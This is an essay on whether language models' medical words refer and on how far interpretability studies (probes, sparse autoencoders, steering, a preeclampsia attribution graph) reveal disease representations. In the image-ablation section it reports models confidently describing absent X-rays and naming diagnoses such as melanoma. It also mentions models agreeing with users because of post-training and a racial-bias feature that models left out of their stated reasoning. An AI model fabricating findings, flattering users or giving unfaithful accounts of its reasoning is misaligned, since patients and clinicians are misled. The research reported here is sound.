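In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" refers to elms. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. Speakers can rely on experts who know the difference.

In 1979, Tyler Burge imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and knows many true things about it. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts that his belief about arthritis was false. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers such pains in the thigh. There, his word means something different, and his sentence could be true. The man himself is the same in both cases, so what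 he means must depend partly on how other people use the word.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this line of thought to language models. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with a proof that was Gödel's. When Luke repeats the sentence, he is wrong about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief fits Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be wrong about anyone. Like Luke, James Lind was still talking about scurvy when he explained it by damp air and blocked pores. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word can refer because its history of use leads back to the thing, whether or not the speaker knows that history. Language models train on words with such histories, including "guarding", whose uses in medical text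 lead back to doctors pressing on tense abdomens.

This is enough only if a model belongs to the community whose words it uses, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. Burge's patient shows such an intention by accepting the correction. A model usually accepts corrections too, but this is weak evidence of such an intention because post-training often teaches models to agree with people.

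Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and has learned to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people would say that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. But people may be responding to Izzy's human brain and his desire to get out as much as to his messages.

If the argument works, it shows only that a model's medical words can refer to things, not that the model knows much about them. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so a model could refer to guarding and still be useless at a bedside.

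### Can training give a model's states something to be about?

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about a model's internal states as well as its words. These states are vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so they call the difficulty the vector grounding problem. They separate five things that people mean by grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example with "guarding" |
|---|---|---|
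| Referential | A word or state and the thing itself | The tensed muscles of actual patients |
| Sensorimotor | A word and a sensory or motor representation | The feel of a hard abdomen under the hand |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Peritonitis", "involuntary" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Two doctors checking that they mean the same sign |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | An entry in a medical database |

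"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects representations to things in the world, solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to more representations. It makes the same objection to Harnad's solution, which grounds words in sensory experience. When a doctor feels a hard abdomen, the feeling is itself a state of the doctor's brain, and something has to make that state about the patient's muscles.

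Some theories of how brain states represent things set two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have acquired the function of carrying that information through selection or learning, which makes error possible. Smoke has no such function, so smoke without fire is not an error. Some neurons in the visual cortex were selected by evolution to detect edges, so they are in error if they fire when no edge is there.

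Language models get information about the world through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how most people know about enriched uranium: they have only heard about it from others, but they can still think and talk about it. It is harder to show that a model has a function that depends on the world. Training a model to predict the next token gives it the function of predicting text, and by that standard the only mistake is an unlikely token. But in post-training, people often rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, so what the model learns depends on the facts. When the model then gives a false answer, it fails at something it acquired the function of doing. Beckmann and Queloz also hold that training is a form of selection that can give a model's internal states such functions.

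The argument's weak point is that raters reward what they believe, whether or not it is true. If they reliably preferred a confidently stated falsehood about back pain, training would reinforce it, and the model's states might have the function of tracking approval. The argument is stronger when the reward comes from a biopsy or a measured potassium level, because the reward then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

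*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the separate question of what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that models understand anything. But their account does provide a sense in which a wrong answer about a patient is a mistake about the patient, and not just an improbable string. A more recent account, *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), places more weight on the traces that people's use of words has left in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations. To the extent that it relies on those relations, it again faces the problem of the swapped "left" and "right".

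### Libraries and librarians

Another view is that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library, that passes on what people have written and means nothing itself. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend this view as strongly as they can. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into a broken copier. Its meaning is derivative because it comes from the author of the original. Language models write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can have derivative meaning too. The words inherit their meaning from the training text, and the sentences make sense because that text did. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A library-like model could therefore write a new and meaningful discharge summary without having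 any beliefs about the patient.

They then describe a case that this defence doesn't cover. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up a name for them and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the reference can't come from earlier uses of the name. A doctor could do something similar by pasting in notes on twelve patients and asking the model to make up a name for any subgroup whose rash came before the fever.

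Lederman and Mahowald say the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to that person. This would be evidence that models have beliefs and intentions according to interpretationism, a view many philosophers reject, which holds that a system has them if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald also consider whether the reference could come from the people who rate answers, build the model, write the prompt or read the reply. They find the reader the most promising option for the library view. They argue against the prompt-writer on the grounds that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt, but not everyone will share that intuition about such a strange event.

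A model could be a librarian in this sense without knowing any medicine, since Lederman and Mahowald also attribute beliefs and intentions to rabbits and spiders. The replies to Bender and Koller make it hard to insist that a model's medical words refer to nothing. But someone can refer to a thing without being able to recognise it, and the octopus still couldn't recognise guarding in a patient.

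### What clinicians know but cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described a student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs with a few blotches between them, and the radiologist seems to be making things up. After weeks of looking at X-rays while listening to comments on them, the student begins to see the lungs, and then scars and signs of disease. The student needs both the X-rays and the comments to learn this.

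If much of clinical skill is like this, a system trained on text can't have all of it, because some of it was never written down. Crepitus under the skin is said to feel like puffed rice, but a reader who has never touched puffed rice can't learn the feeling from that description. Bender and Koller similarly note that children learn words when an adult is attending to the same thing they are, and not from television. Bedside teaching works the same way, as when a teacher and student press on the same abdomen and the teacher tells the student that the tension they feel is called guarding.

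This argument is good when applied to text but much weaker when applied to neural networks in general. Polanyi was arguing against the idea that all knowledge consists of explicit statements and rules. A network that reads X-rays doesn't work from explicit rules either, and its developers often can't say what it has learned. A text-only model lacks the right input. A network trained on pressure readings from thousands of abdominal examinations, together with what surgeons later found, might learn to detect guarding even if no one could put the skill into words.

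*Hermeneutics as impediment to AI in medicine* (Karches, 2025) makes a broader argument, based on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. Karches thinks that predictions that AI will replace doctors wrongly assume that statements can capture knowledge without losing any meaning. He gives three reasons, which he takes from Gadamer or builds on Gadamer's ideas. People interpret what they read and hear through judgements inherited from their place in history. They understand one another through dialogue that can call each person's assumptions into question, which Gadamer calls a fusion of horizons. They also have bodies, which shape what they perceive. Karches concludes that AI can help doctors but faces inherent limits in taking a history, examining a patient, reasoning about a diagnosis and agreeing on a treatment.

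Karches's argument is more convincing for some of these tasks than for others. Examining a patient requires a body. Agreeing on a treatment can require the kind of dialogue Gadamer described, as with the woman who refused goitre surgery, whose doctor first had to notice an assumption about scars. Diagnostic reasoning is a harder case for Karches, because doctors often do it from written notes about patients they haven't met, for example when a colleague asks for advice. Models also inherit past judgements, including bad ones such as the race-based kidney formulas. Karches holds that such judgements differ from the rules that guide generative AI. But if a trained network doesn't consist of statements or explicit rules, the claim that statements can't capture human understanding doesn't by itself show that the network can't.

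### Treating diseases you have never had

Oncologists who have never had cancer still understand tumours, but they have seen many of them. So their example doesn't show that someone can understand a disease without ever meeting a patient.

Smallpox is a better comparison, because the last known case was in 1978 and a doctor who qualified this century has almost certainly never seen one. Such doctors know from books that smallpox spots are all at the same stage and are densest on the face and limbs, whereas chickenpox spots come in crops and are densest on the trunk. When they say "smallpox" they mean the disease, and they could probably recognise a case. But they have seen other rashes and touched other people's skin, and they build their idea of smallpox from those experiences. A model trained only on text has nothing like that to build on. So the comparison shows that doctors can mean something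 by the name of a disease they have never seen, but not that a system with no experience of the world can do the same.

Whether understanding pain requires having felt it is a separate question about experience, not about reference or causes. If the argument from community is right, a speaker who has never felt pain can still use the word "pain" to refer to it.

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and they provide some evidence of how never feeling it affects a person's understanding of it. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared twelve of them with people who could feel pain. When video clips of injuries didn't show how the injured person reacted, those who had never felt pain rated the pain lower than the others did, but they judged pain from faces about as well. So it seems that someone can learn to recognise pain from other people's reactions, and that having felt it helps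 when there are no reactions to go by. The group was small, and its members had presumably felt other unpleasant things, such as fear, which may not be true of any language model. A model trained on millions of descriptions of pain might accurately estimate a patient's pain from what the patient says. But if fully grasping the concept requires having felt pain, the model would not fully grasp it, even if its estimates were accurate.

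### Do images and measurements solve the problem?

The leading models now take in images as well as text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would link the word "guarding" to the feel of a hard abdomen, but they don't think predicting recordings would by itself make its states about patients. They accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, which could make a large practical difference in medicine.

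Measurements are a simpler case. Doctors can't see or feel the potassium in a patient's blood. A laboratory machine measures it, and the doctor reads "6.1" on a screen. A model connected to the same laboratory system receives the same number, produced by the same blood. So the doctor is not obviously in closer contact with the patient's potassium than the model is, although only the doctor has any contact with guarding.

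A model's answer is about a patient in any useful sense only if it depends on information about that patient, however the model receives it. When that information includes an image, researchers can test this by removing the image.

### Answers about images that aren't there

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave six models multiple-choice questions with medical images from two journals, then removed the images. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. A doctor could also answer many such questions from the written description, so this isn't necessarily a fault. The team therefore picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would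 give 20%. Much of its success without the image seems to have depended on the wrong options, because its score fell to 20% when Gu and colleagues replaced all four with irrelevant ones.

In another test they took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% on the original images and 51.7% on the new ones. Gu and colleagues see this as a sign of shallow associations, though they admit that the new images may have been harder. But a model that ignored the images would give the same answer both times and could never be right about both. GPT-5 must therefore have followed the image on at least

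83.3% + 51.7% − 100% = 35%

of the questions. It was using the images, though not reliably.

More worryingly, models often describe medical images they haven't been given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for diagnoses from images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro often named urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore get a diagnosis of skin cancer.

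Asadi and colleagues also divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. Across six benchmarks it averaged 70% to 80%. The score overstates the problem, because guessing counts towards it. One of the six, a set of radiology questions called VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, where tossing a coin gets 50%, so a model that scored 80% on it with images would have a mirage score of 63% from coin tosses alone. One can correct for this by subtracting the chance score from both figures before dividing. The table does this for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level questions with five options each, using the team's own counts:

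| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Asadi and colleagues write that every model got more of its score from the text than from the images. These counts don't support that claim for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 39.9 points from the images. After the researchers removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, Gemini 3 Pro still answered 52.3% of the remaining questions correctly with the image.

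They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions must have contained clues to the answers, so the result is better evidence about the benchmark than about the models. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes how a model can learn that, in chest X-ray datasets, certain ways of asking a question nearly always go with the answer "yes".

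Studies of smaller or more specialised models find larger failures. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) covers eight openly available systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One system answered yes whatever the image showed. Four did use the image, but on about half of the questions they had answered correctly, they repeated their answer when the researchers swapped in an X-ray for which the opposite answer was right. In *ModaLens* (2026), 427 swaps changed the correct answer. Accuracy on the new images was no lower for the easy questions about which body part they showed, but it was 65 points lower for questions about disease, where the answers mostly failed to follow the image.

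Text can also override what an image shows. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that when models, including Gemini 3 Pro, received text that conflicted with the image, their accuracy fell to between 17% and 34%, below chance. MedGemma, a medical model, dropped only from 76% to 72% when the image changed but the text stayed the same.

GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the study by Gu and colleagues, scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions given without their images because it so often refused to answer. Refusing was right, just as a doctor who finds no image attached would ask for it. Developers can train models to do this. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), open models that were not specifically medical answered between 70% and 98% of questions whose image was missing or wrong, by one automatic grader's count. After training,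 they answered between 3% and 19%. They caught blank images very easily, but a wrong image of the right kind is harder to catch because it could fit the question. In a hospital, such an image could be another patient's scan.

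## What has been found inside models when they read a medical case?

A model's description of an X-ray it never received can read exactly like its description of a real one, so the answer alone may not show how the model produced it. Researchers can also study the calculations between the input and the answer. With an openly available model, they can record every number it computes while processing a patient's notes, change some of those numbers and run the model again, which nobody can do with a doctor. The hard part is working out what the numbers represent.

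### Features, probes and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer every token has a state, a list of several thousand numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything recognisable, but certain combinations do. A feature is a direction in this space of numbers that responds to one recognisable concept, such as a disease. To find how active a feature is, one multiplies the state by the direction, number by number, and adds up the results. With three numbers instead of thousands, and invented values:

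state h = (2, 1, −1)

feature direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

activity = h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each state from a handful of directions out of many thousands. The training doesn't specify which concepts to look for, so people or another language model name the directions afterwards by reading the passages where each one is most active. These names can mislead. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, ran hospital notes through Google's Gemma 2 models and found that a feature publicly labelled as being about vehicle maintenance and repairs was active on heart valve replacements. It probably responds to replacing parts in general, and whoever labelled it had only seen it on ordinary text.

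A probe works the other way round. Researchers choose the concept first, collect states from texts with and without it, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. A linear probe learns its own direction w and a constant b, and turns the result into a probability:

P(concept is present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Features and probes give each text a score, and AUROC measures how well the scores separate two groups of texts. It is the chance that a random text from the positive group scores higher than a random text from the negative group. Suppose a feature scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on three notes about heart patients, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four notes about other patients. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a heart patient's note with another patient's note. The heart patient's note scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 10/12 = 0.83. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5,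 and perfect separation would give 1.

A high AUROC can still come with many false alarms. If the scores for heart notes and for other notes follow bell curves of the same width, then at an AUROC of 0.90, a cutoff that catches 80% of the heart notes also flags about 17% of the others. If one note in 17 is about the heart, a thousand notes would produce about 47 correct flags and 156 false ones.

Steering means changing the state while the model runs:

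h′ = h + αv

In the example above, α = 3 raises the feature's activity from 2 to 5, and α = −2 lowers it to 0. The later layers then process the altered state. If the answer changes in a way that fits the concept, and a change of the same size in a random direction doesn't have that effect, the model must be using something that lies along the feature's direction.

Ahsan and Wallace steered a feature that was most active on mentions of Black patients. In hospital notes it was also active on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. They gave the two Gemma 2 models summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one, while strengthening a matching feature for white patients changed it by −1 and +9 points. The prompt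 made the models state the patient's race before answering, so part of the effect may have come from the word they had just written. The models never mentioned race in the reasoning they gave for their answers. Switching the feature off made invented patient stories less stereotyped, but it did not reliably reduce bias on real notes. A feature that affects a model's answers can therefore be a prejudice rather than medical knowledge.

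### What a probe can read and the model ignores

Many claims about what models "know" depend on probes, which are easier to run than steering experiments. But a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then trained probes on labels assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. ELMo could not have represented these labels, so a probe could only succeed by memorising which word had which label. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, while a plain linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The quality of the first probe's result on the real task is therefore hard to credit to ELMo, since the probe could have learned nearly everything by itself.

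The other problem is that a probe can find information that is really in a model's state but that no later step uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this information "leftover". In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was no help with that task, yet probes could still distinguish past from present in other sentences about 80% of the time. Much of this information came from the ready-made word representations that the networks started with.

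Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses particular information by deleting it. A probe could identify where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting that information changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.0% to 94.2%, so BERT had not been using it at that stage. Deleting broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut the accuracy to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 90%.

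Newer models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction used by a truthfulness probe in Gemma 2 into features. Switching off features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Switching off features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and random features 1%. The contrast was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, on statements the team had not used to choose the features. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials where the model had just given a wrong one, compared with 2% for guessing. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a similar gap in clinical triage.

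Accurately detecting "heart failure" inside a model with a probe would be weak evidence that the model uses the concept. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats probes mainly as a way to decide where to intervene, and the intervention provides the evidence of use.

### A pregnant woman with high blood pressure

The best-known intervention on a medical case is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers of the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described to the model a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They then asked which one other symptom the doctor should ask about.

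A doctor would suspect preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure and damage to organs such as the liver and kidneys. Claude's most likely answer was visual disturbances, and the next was protein in the urine. Both are standard signs of preeclampsia.

Lindsey and colleagues then made an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. Features for the woman's pregnancy, pain, headache, blood pressure and liver results together activated a group of features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed the most, followed by blood pressure. Some of the preeclampsia features respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia" in other texts, though the word does not appear in this prompt. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for further signs of the condition, including the two that Claude was most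 likely to name.

Features for rival diagnoses were active at the same time, particularly disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which also cause pain in the upper right abdomen. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, activity dropped in the features for other signs of preeclampsia, and Claude's most likely suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. The already active features for the rival diagnosis seem to have driven the new suggestion.

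Memorised phrasing does not easily explain this result. If Claude had only learned that "visual disturbances" tends to follow text like this, suppressing a diagnosis that the text never mentions should have done nothing or produced a random answer. Instead, the new answer fitted the second-best diagnosis. So in this case the model reached its answer at least partly through an internal step that represented a disease.

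The step could still be shallow. The graph shows findings adding weight to a diagnosis, which then adds weight to its other signs. Adding up a score for each finding would do much the same. A careful doctor also wouldn't have given the answer about appetite, because even with preeclampsia ruled out, a blood pressure of 162/98 would still need explaining, and gallbladder disease doesn't explain it. The comparison is a bit unfair, though, because suppressing features is not the same as giving the model evidence against a diagnosis.

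Lindsey and colleagues caution that their examples are quite simple, with textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis, whereas real patients are often much more ambiguous. Their diagram is only a partial account because many other medical features were active, including some with no clear bearing on the diagnosis. They also think the model uses many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. In one example, they described a woman with a sudden severe headache that began at the gym, and Claude sensibly suggested asking about neck stiffness, which can point to bleeding around the brain. Features for meningitis were also active, although it wasn't a likely diagnosis.

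Lindsey and colleagues could not fully interpret another of their examples. A man of 45 has been tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles swell by evening. Claude suggested asking about chest pain. As expected, swollen ankles and breathlessness activated features for heart failure. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also contributed to the suggestion, and hardly any of the man's symptoms seemed to activate them. Asking about chest pain is useful because it helps to tell the two conditions apart. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude was comparing how likely chest pain is in each condition, or whether its knowledge that a blocked artery can kill quickly had affected the answer. Claude's written explanation gave sensible reasons about diagnosis and urgency, but the graph didn't confirm that those reasons had produced the suggestion.

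### Seventeen chapters of disease

One patient's case can show that something happens in a model, but not how often. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for disease features on a much larger scale. They used 8,617 discharge summaries, the notes a hospital writes when a patient leaves, and eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Professional coders had already given each patient diagnosis codes for billing, and the researchers used the main code to sort the notes into 17 chapters of ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases. They chose the best features using half of the notes and tested them on the other half.

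The best single feature for a chapter reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. These scores were surprisingly close to those of probes that could use the whole state, which mostly reached 0.90 to 0.93.

But ICD-9 chapters are very broad. The circulatory chapter includes heart attacks, strokes, varicose veins and haemorrhoids. A clerk with no medical training could learn to sort notes into groups this broad. The researchers also left in each note's "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so the models, unlike Claude in the case of the pregnant woman, didn't have to work out what was wrong with the patient. The study shows that models represent a note's broad topic, which is much less specific than a diagnosis.

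The researchers did check whether the features only respond to disease names. They took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active on other texts. In the Qwen models:

| Text | Features active, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full discharge notes from the chapter | 10 (by design) |
| The bare name of a diagnosis | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| The title of the chapter | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| Notes from a neighbouring chapter | 0.3 to 0.6 |
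| Sentences about geography, sport and food | 0.016 at most |

So the name of a disease alone is not enough to activate the features. The comparison with neighbouring chapters is the most convincing control, because those texts are also full hospital notes, while a three-word diagnosis gives a feature very little to respond to. But a heart patient's note also contains many words such as "stent" and "echocardiogram", so the controls don't rule out that the features respond to a specialty's vocabulary.

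Another check applied the same directions, unchanged, to excerpts from patient questions, which are written in a different style. In the Qwen models, between 45% and 86% of the advantage over guessing remained, so the features do not depend entirely on quirks of one hospital's notes.

The paper also has some mistakes. The counts for the 17 chapters add up to 9,217, not 8,617. The multiple-choice question given to the models paired eleven of the chapter names with the wrong code ranges. For example, it gave circulatory diseases the codes 460 to 519, which belong to respiratory diseases. A model that knew the codes would have received conflicting information.

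### Pushing a model towards the right answer

Vaidyanathan and colleagues next steered the models towards the correct chapter during that question. In four of the five Qwen models, this raised the probability of the correct letter by 4 to 7 percentage points. Steering in random directions or directly towards the answer letter had a much smaller effect. The researchers report a positive effect in all eleven models, but in the Gemma models it was less than 2 points, and for two of those models the margin of error includes zero.

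They also steered three models while they wrote out a diagnosis in their own words for 1,624 notes. Between 1.1 and 2.3 more answers per hundred then fell in the correct chapter. The net gain hides changes in both directions. If every answer that changed went from wrong to right or from right to wrong, which fits the reported p-values, the figures break down like this:

| Model | Net gain per hundred | Newly right | Newly wrong | p-value |
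|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.1 | 46 | 28 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 2.3 | 87 | 49 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 1.2 | 69 | 49 | 0.080 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if steering had no effect. For the Gemma result, it is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference could be due to chance.

More importantly, the researchers already knew the correct chapter and steered the model towards it. They argue that a hospital usually knows which department a patient is in, which is reasonable, but a doctor could also just type "cardiology" into the prompt. They also scored only whether the answer fell in the right chapter, so a model steered towards circulatory disease would have got credit for naming a stroke in a patient with a heart attack. The experiment is decent evidence that these directions affect what the models write, but very weak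 evidence that steering improves diagnosis.

This study also found a gap between the information that can be read from a model's internal states and the information the model uses. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapter was about equally easy to read at almost every layer, but steering shifted the probability of the correct letter by 28 points at some layers and only 2 at others. The gap was even clearer in II-Medical-8B, a version of Qwen with extra medical training. It gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and scored 6.2%, barely above guessing, although its internal states separated the chapters better than those of any other model in the study. Steering raised the probability of the correct answer from 6.2% to 13.5%. Testing only the model's answers would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from probing its internal states about whether it can tell a heart patient from a psychiatric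 one.

Finally, the researchers tested whether these features predict which answers doctors prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered orthopaedic questions three times each: with no assigned role, in the role of the right specialist, and in the role of a wrong one. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the answers without knowing which was which. The researchers had predicted that the two raters would prefer the answer with more activity along the musculoskeletal direction. Leaving out ties, this prediction was right 56% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance (p = 0.13). On the quarter of comparisons with the largest difference in activity, it was right 76% of the time (38 of 50).

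The 50 judgments behind that last figure come from two people rating the same pairs of answers, so they are not 50 independent tests. There is also a simpler explanation for the high figure. The raters complained that the wrong specialist brought in irrelevant material, such as blood diseases in a question about a knee replacement. An answer that discusses blood diseases will have less musculoskeletal activity, and an orthopaedic surgeon will also like it less. When the right specialist was compared with no role, where both answers would have stayed on topic, the prediction was right only 48% of the time.

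### Where medical knowledge sits

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, tried to map where five open models handle ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. They used four methods. They checked which layers group related prompts together and which layers' parameters matter most to the answer. They removed one layer at a time and used GPT-4o to grade the damage. They also copied a layer's output from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changed to match. For example, they copied from a prompt about a 75-year-old with memory problems (probably dementia) into one about a 5-year-old with memory problems (probably epilepsy).

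In Meta's Llama 3.3, most of the medical knowledge seemed to be in the first half of the layers, while most analyses of Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS suggested it was in the second half. So models don't seem to share a standard medical region, and the location of medical knowledge in one model is a poor guide to its location in another.

Some of the details are odd. Llama's states changed gradually with a patient's age but jumped between 17 and 18 at one layer, which seems to reflect the legal age of adulthood more than biology. The states for a worsening disease did not move steadily away from the healthy state, and some late stages of Parkinson's disease were closer to it than earlier stages were. Llama also grouped drugs more by medical specialty than by how they work. If that is right, it matters for the potassium example, because predicting what a second drug will do depends on how it works,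 not on which specialty prescribes it.

But the evidence for any grouping is thin. Marinescu and colleagues measured it with the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's average distance a to others in its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means that they overlap. The highest score for any layer in the five models was 0.24 for symptoms and 0.21 for diseases, and the Gemma models scored below zero. The evidence that Llama groups by specialty more than by mechanism is a score of 0.19 against 0.07, each uncertain by about 0.1. The prompts for this part were bare statements such as "A patient has headache", so the results are weak evidence of how a model handles a case. Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct map to check theirs against, so they can only look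 for agreement between methods. For drug doses, two of the methods pointed to different layers.

### Does the next patient get the same circuit?

The graph for the pregnant woman covers only one prompt. It would be much more informative if Claude used the same features, connected in the same way, for other women with preeclampsia. Researchers call such a set of connected parts a circuit. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) tested how far circuits carry over from one input to another. They used five small models and six tasks, which included addition and school science questions but no medicine.

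How much the circuits for different examples of the same task overlapped depended on how finely the researchers divided the network. When they divided it into a few hundred large components, typically 88.6% of the circuit for one example consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the examples of that task. But these components were much the same for every task, and removing the circuit for addition hurt addition about as much as removing another task's circuit did. When the researchers divided the network into individual neurons, the circuits were specific to a task, but the typical overlap with the common set fell to 3.9%.

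They also compared two standard methods for finding circuits, measuring overlap as the share of all the parts in either circuit that appear in both. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

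This may not apply to the preeclampsia graph, which uses features rather than neurons. A feature can stay the same while the neurons behind it vary, which is a main reason for using features. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features have similar problems, but their models were small. Using different circuits for different patients wouldn't necessarily be a fault, since doctors also diagnose some patients at a glance and others step by step. But until someone repeats the suppression test on a few hundred varied cases, nobody can say whether Claude 3.5 Haiku usually routes such cases through preeclampsia or only did so in this one.

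### What is left of the deflationary view

In the preeclampsia case, the diagnosis was active inside the model without being mentioned, and the answer changed sensibly when the researchers suppressed it. This one case is enough to refute the simplest deflationary claim, that a model goes from the words of a case to the words of an answer without ever representing the disease in between. The larger studies make it unlikely that the case was a fluke, though they show such representations only for much broader categories.

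On the deflationary view, these internal steps could still be just a chain of word associations, first from findings to a diagnosis and then from the diagnosis to its signs. None of the medical experiments above rules that out. One test would be to change the pregnant woman's case from 30 weeks to 12. Preeclampsia almost never begins before 20 weeks, so a doctor would look for another cause. If pregnancy and high blood pressure each activate the preeclampsia features independently, those features should stay nearly as active as before. If their activity drops sharply, the effect of one finding depends on the others. Even then, the model might only have learned the 20-week rule, and it would still be unclear whether features like these amount to a world model of the disease.

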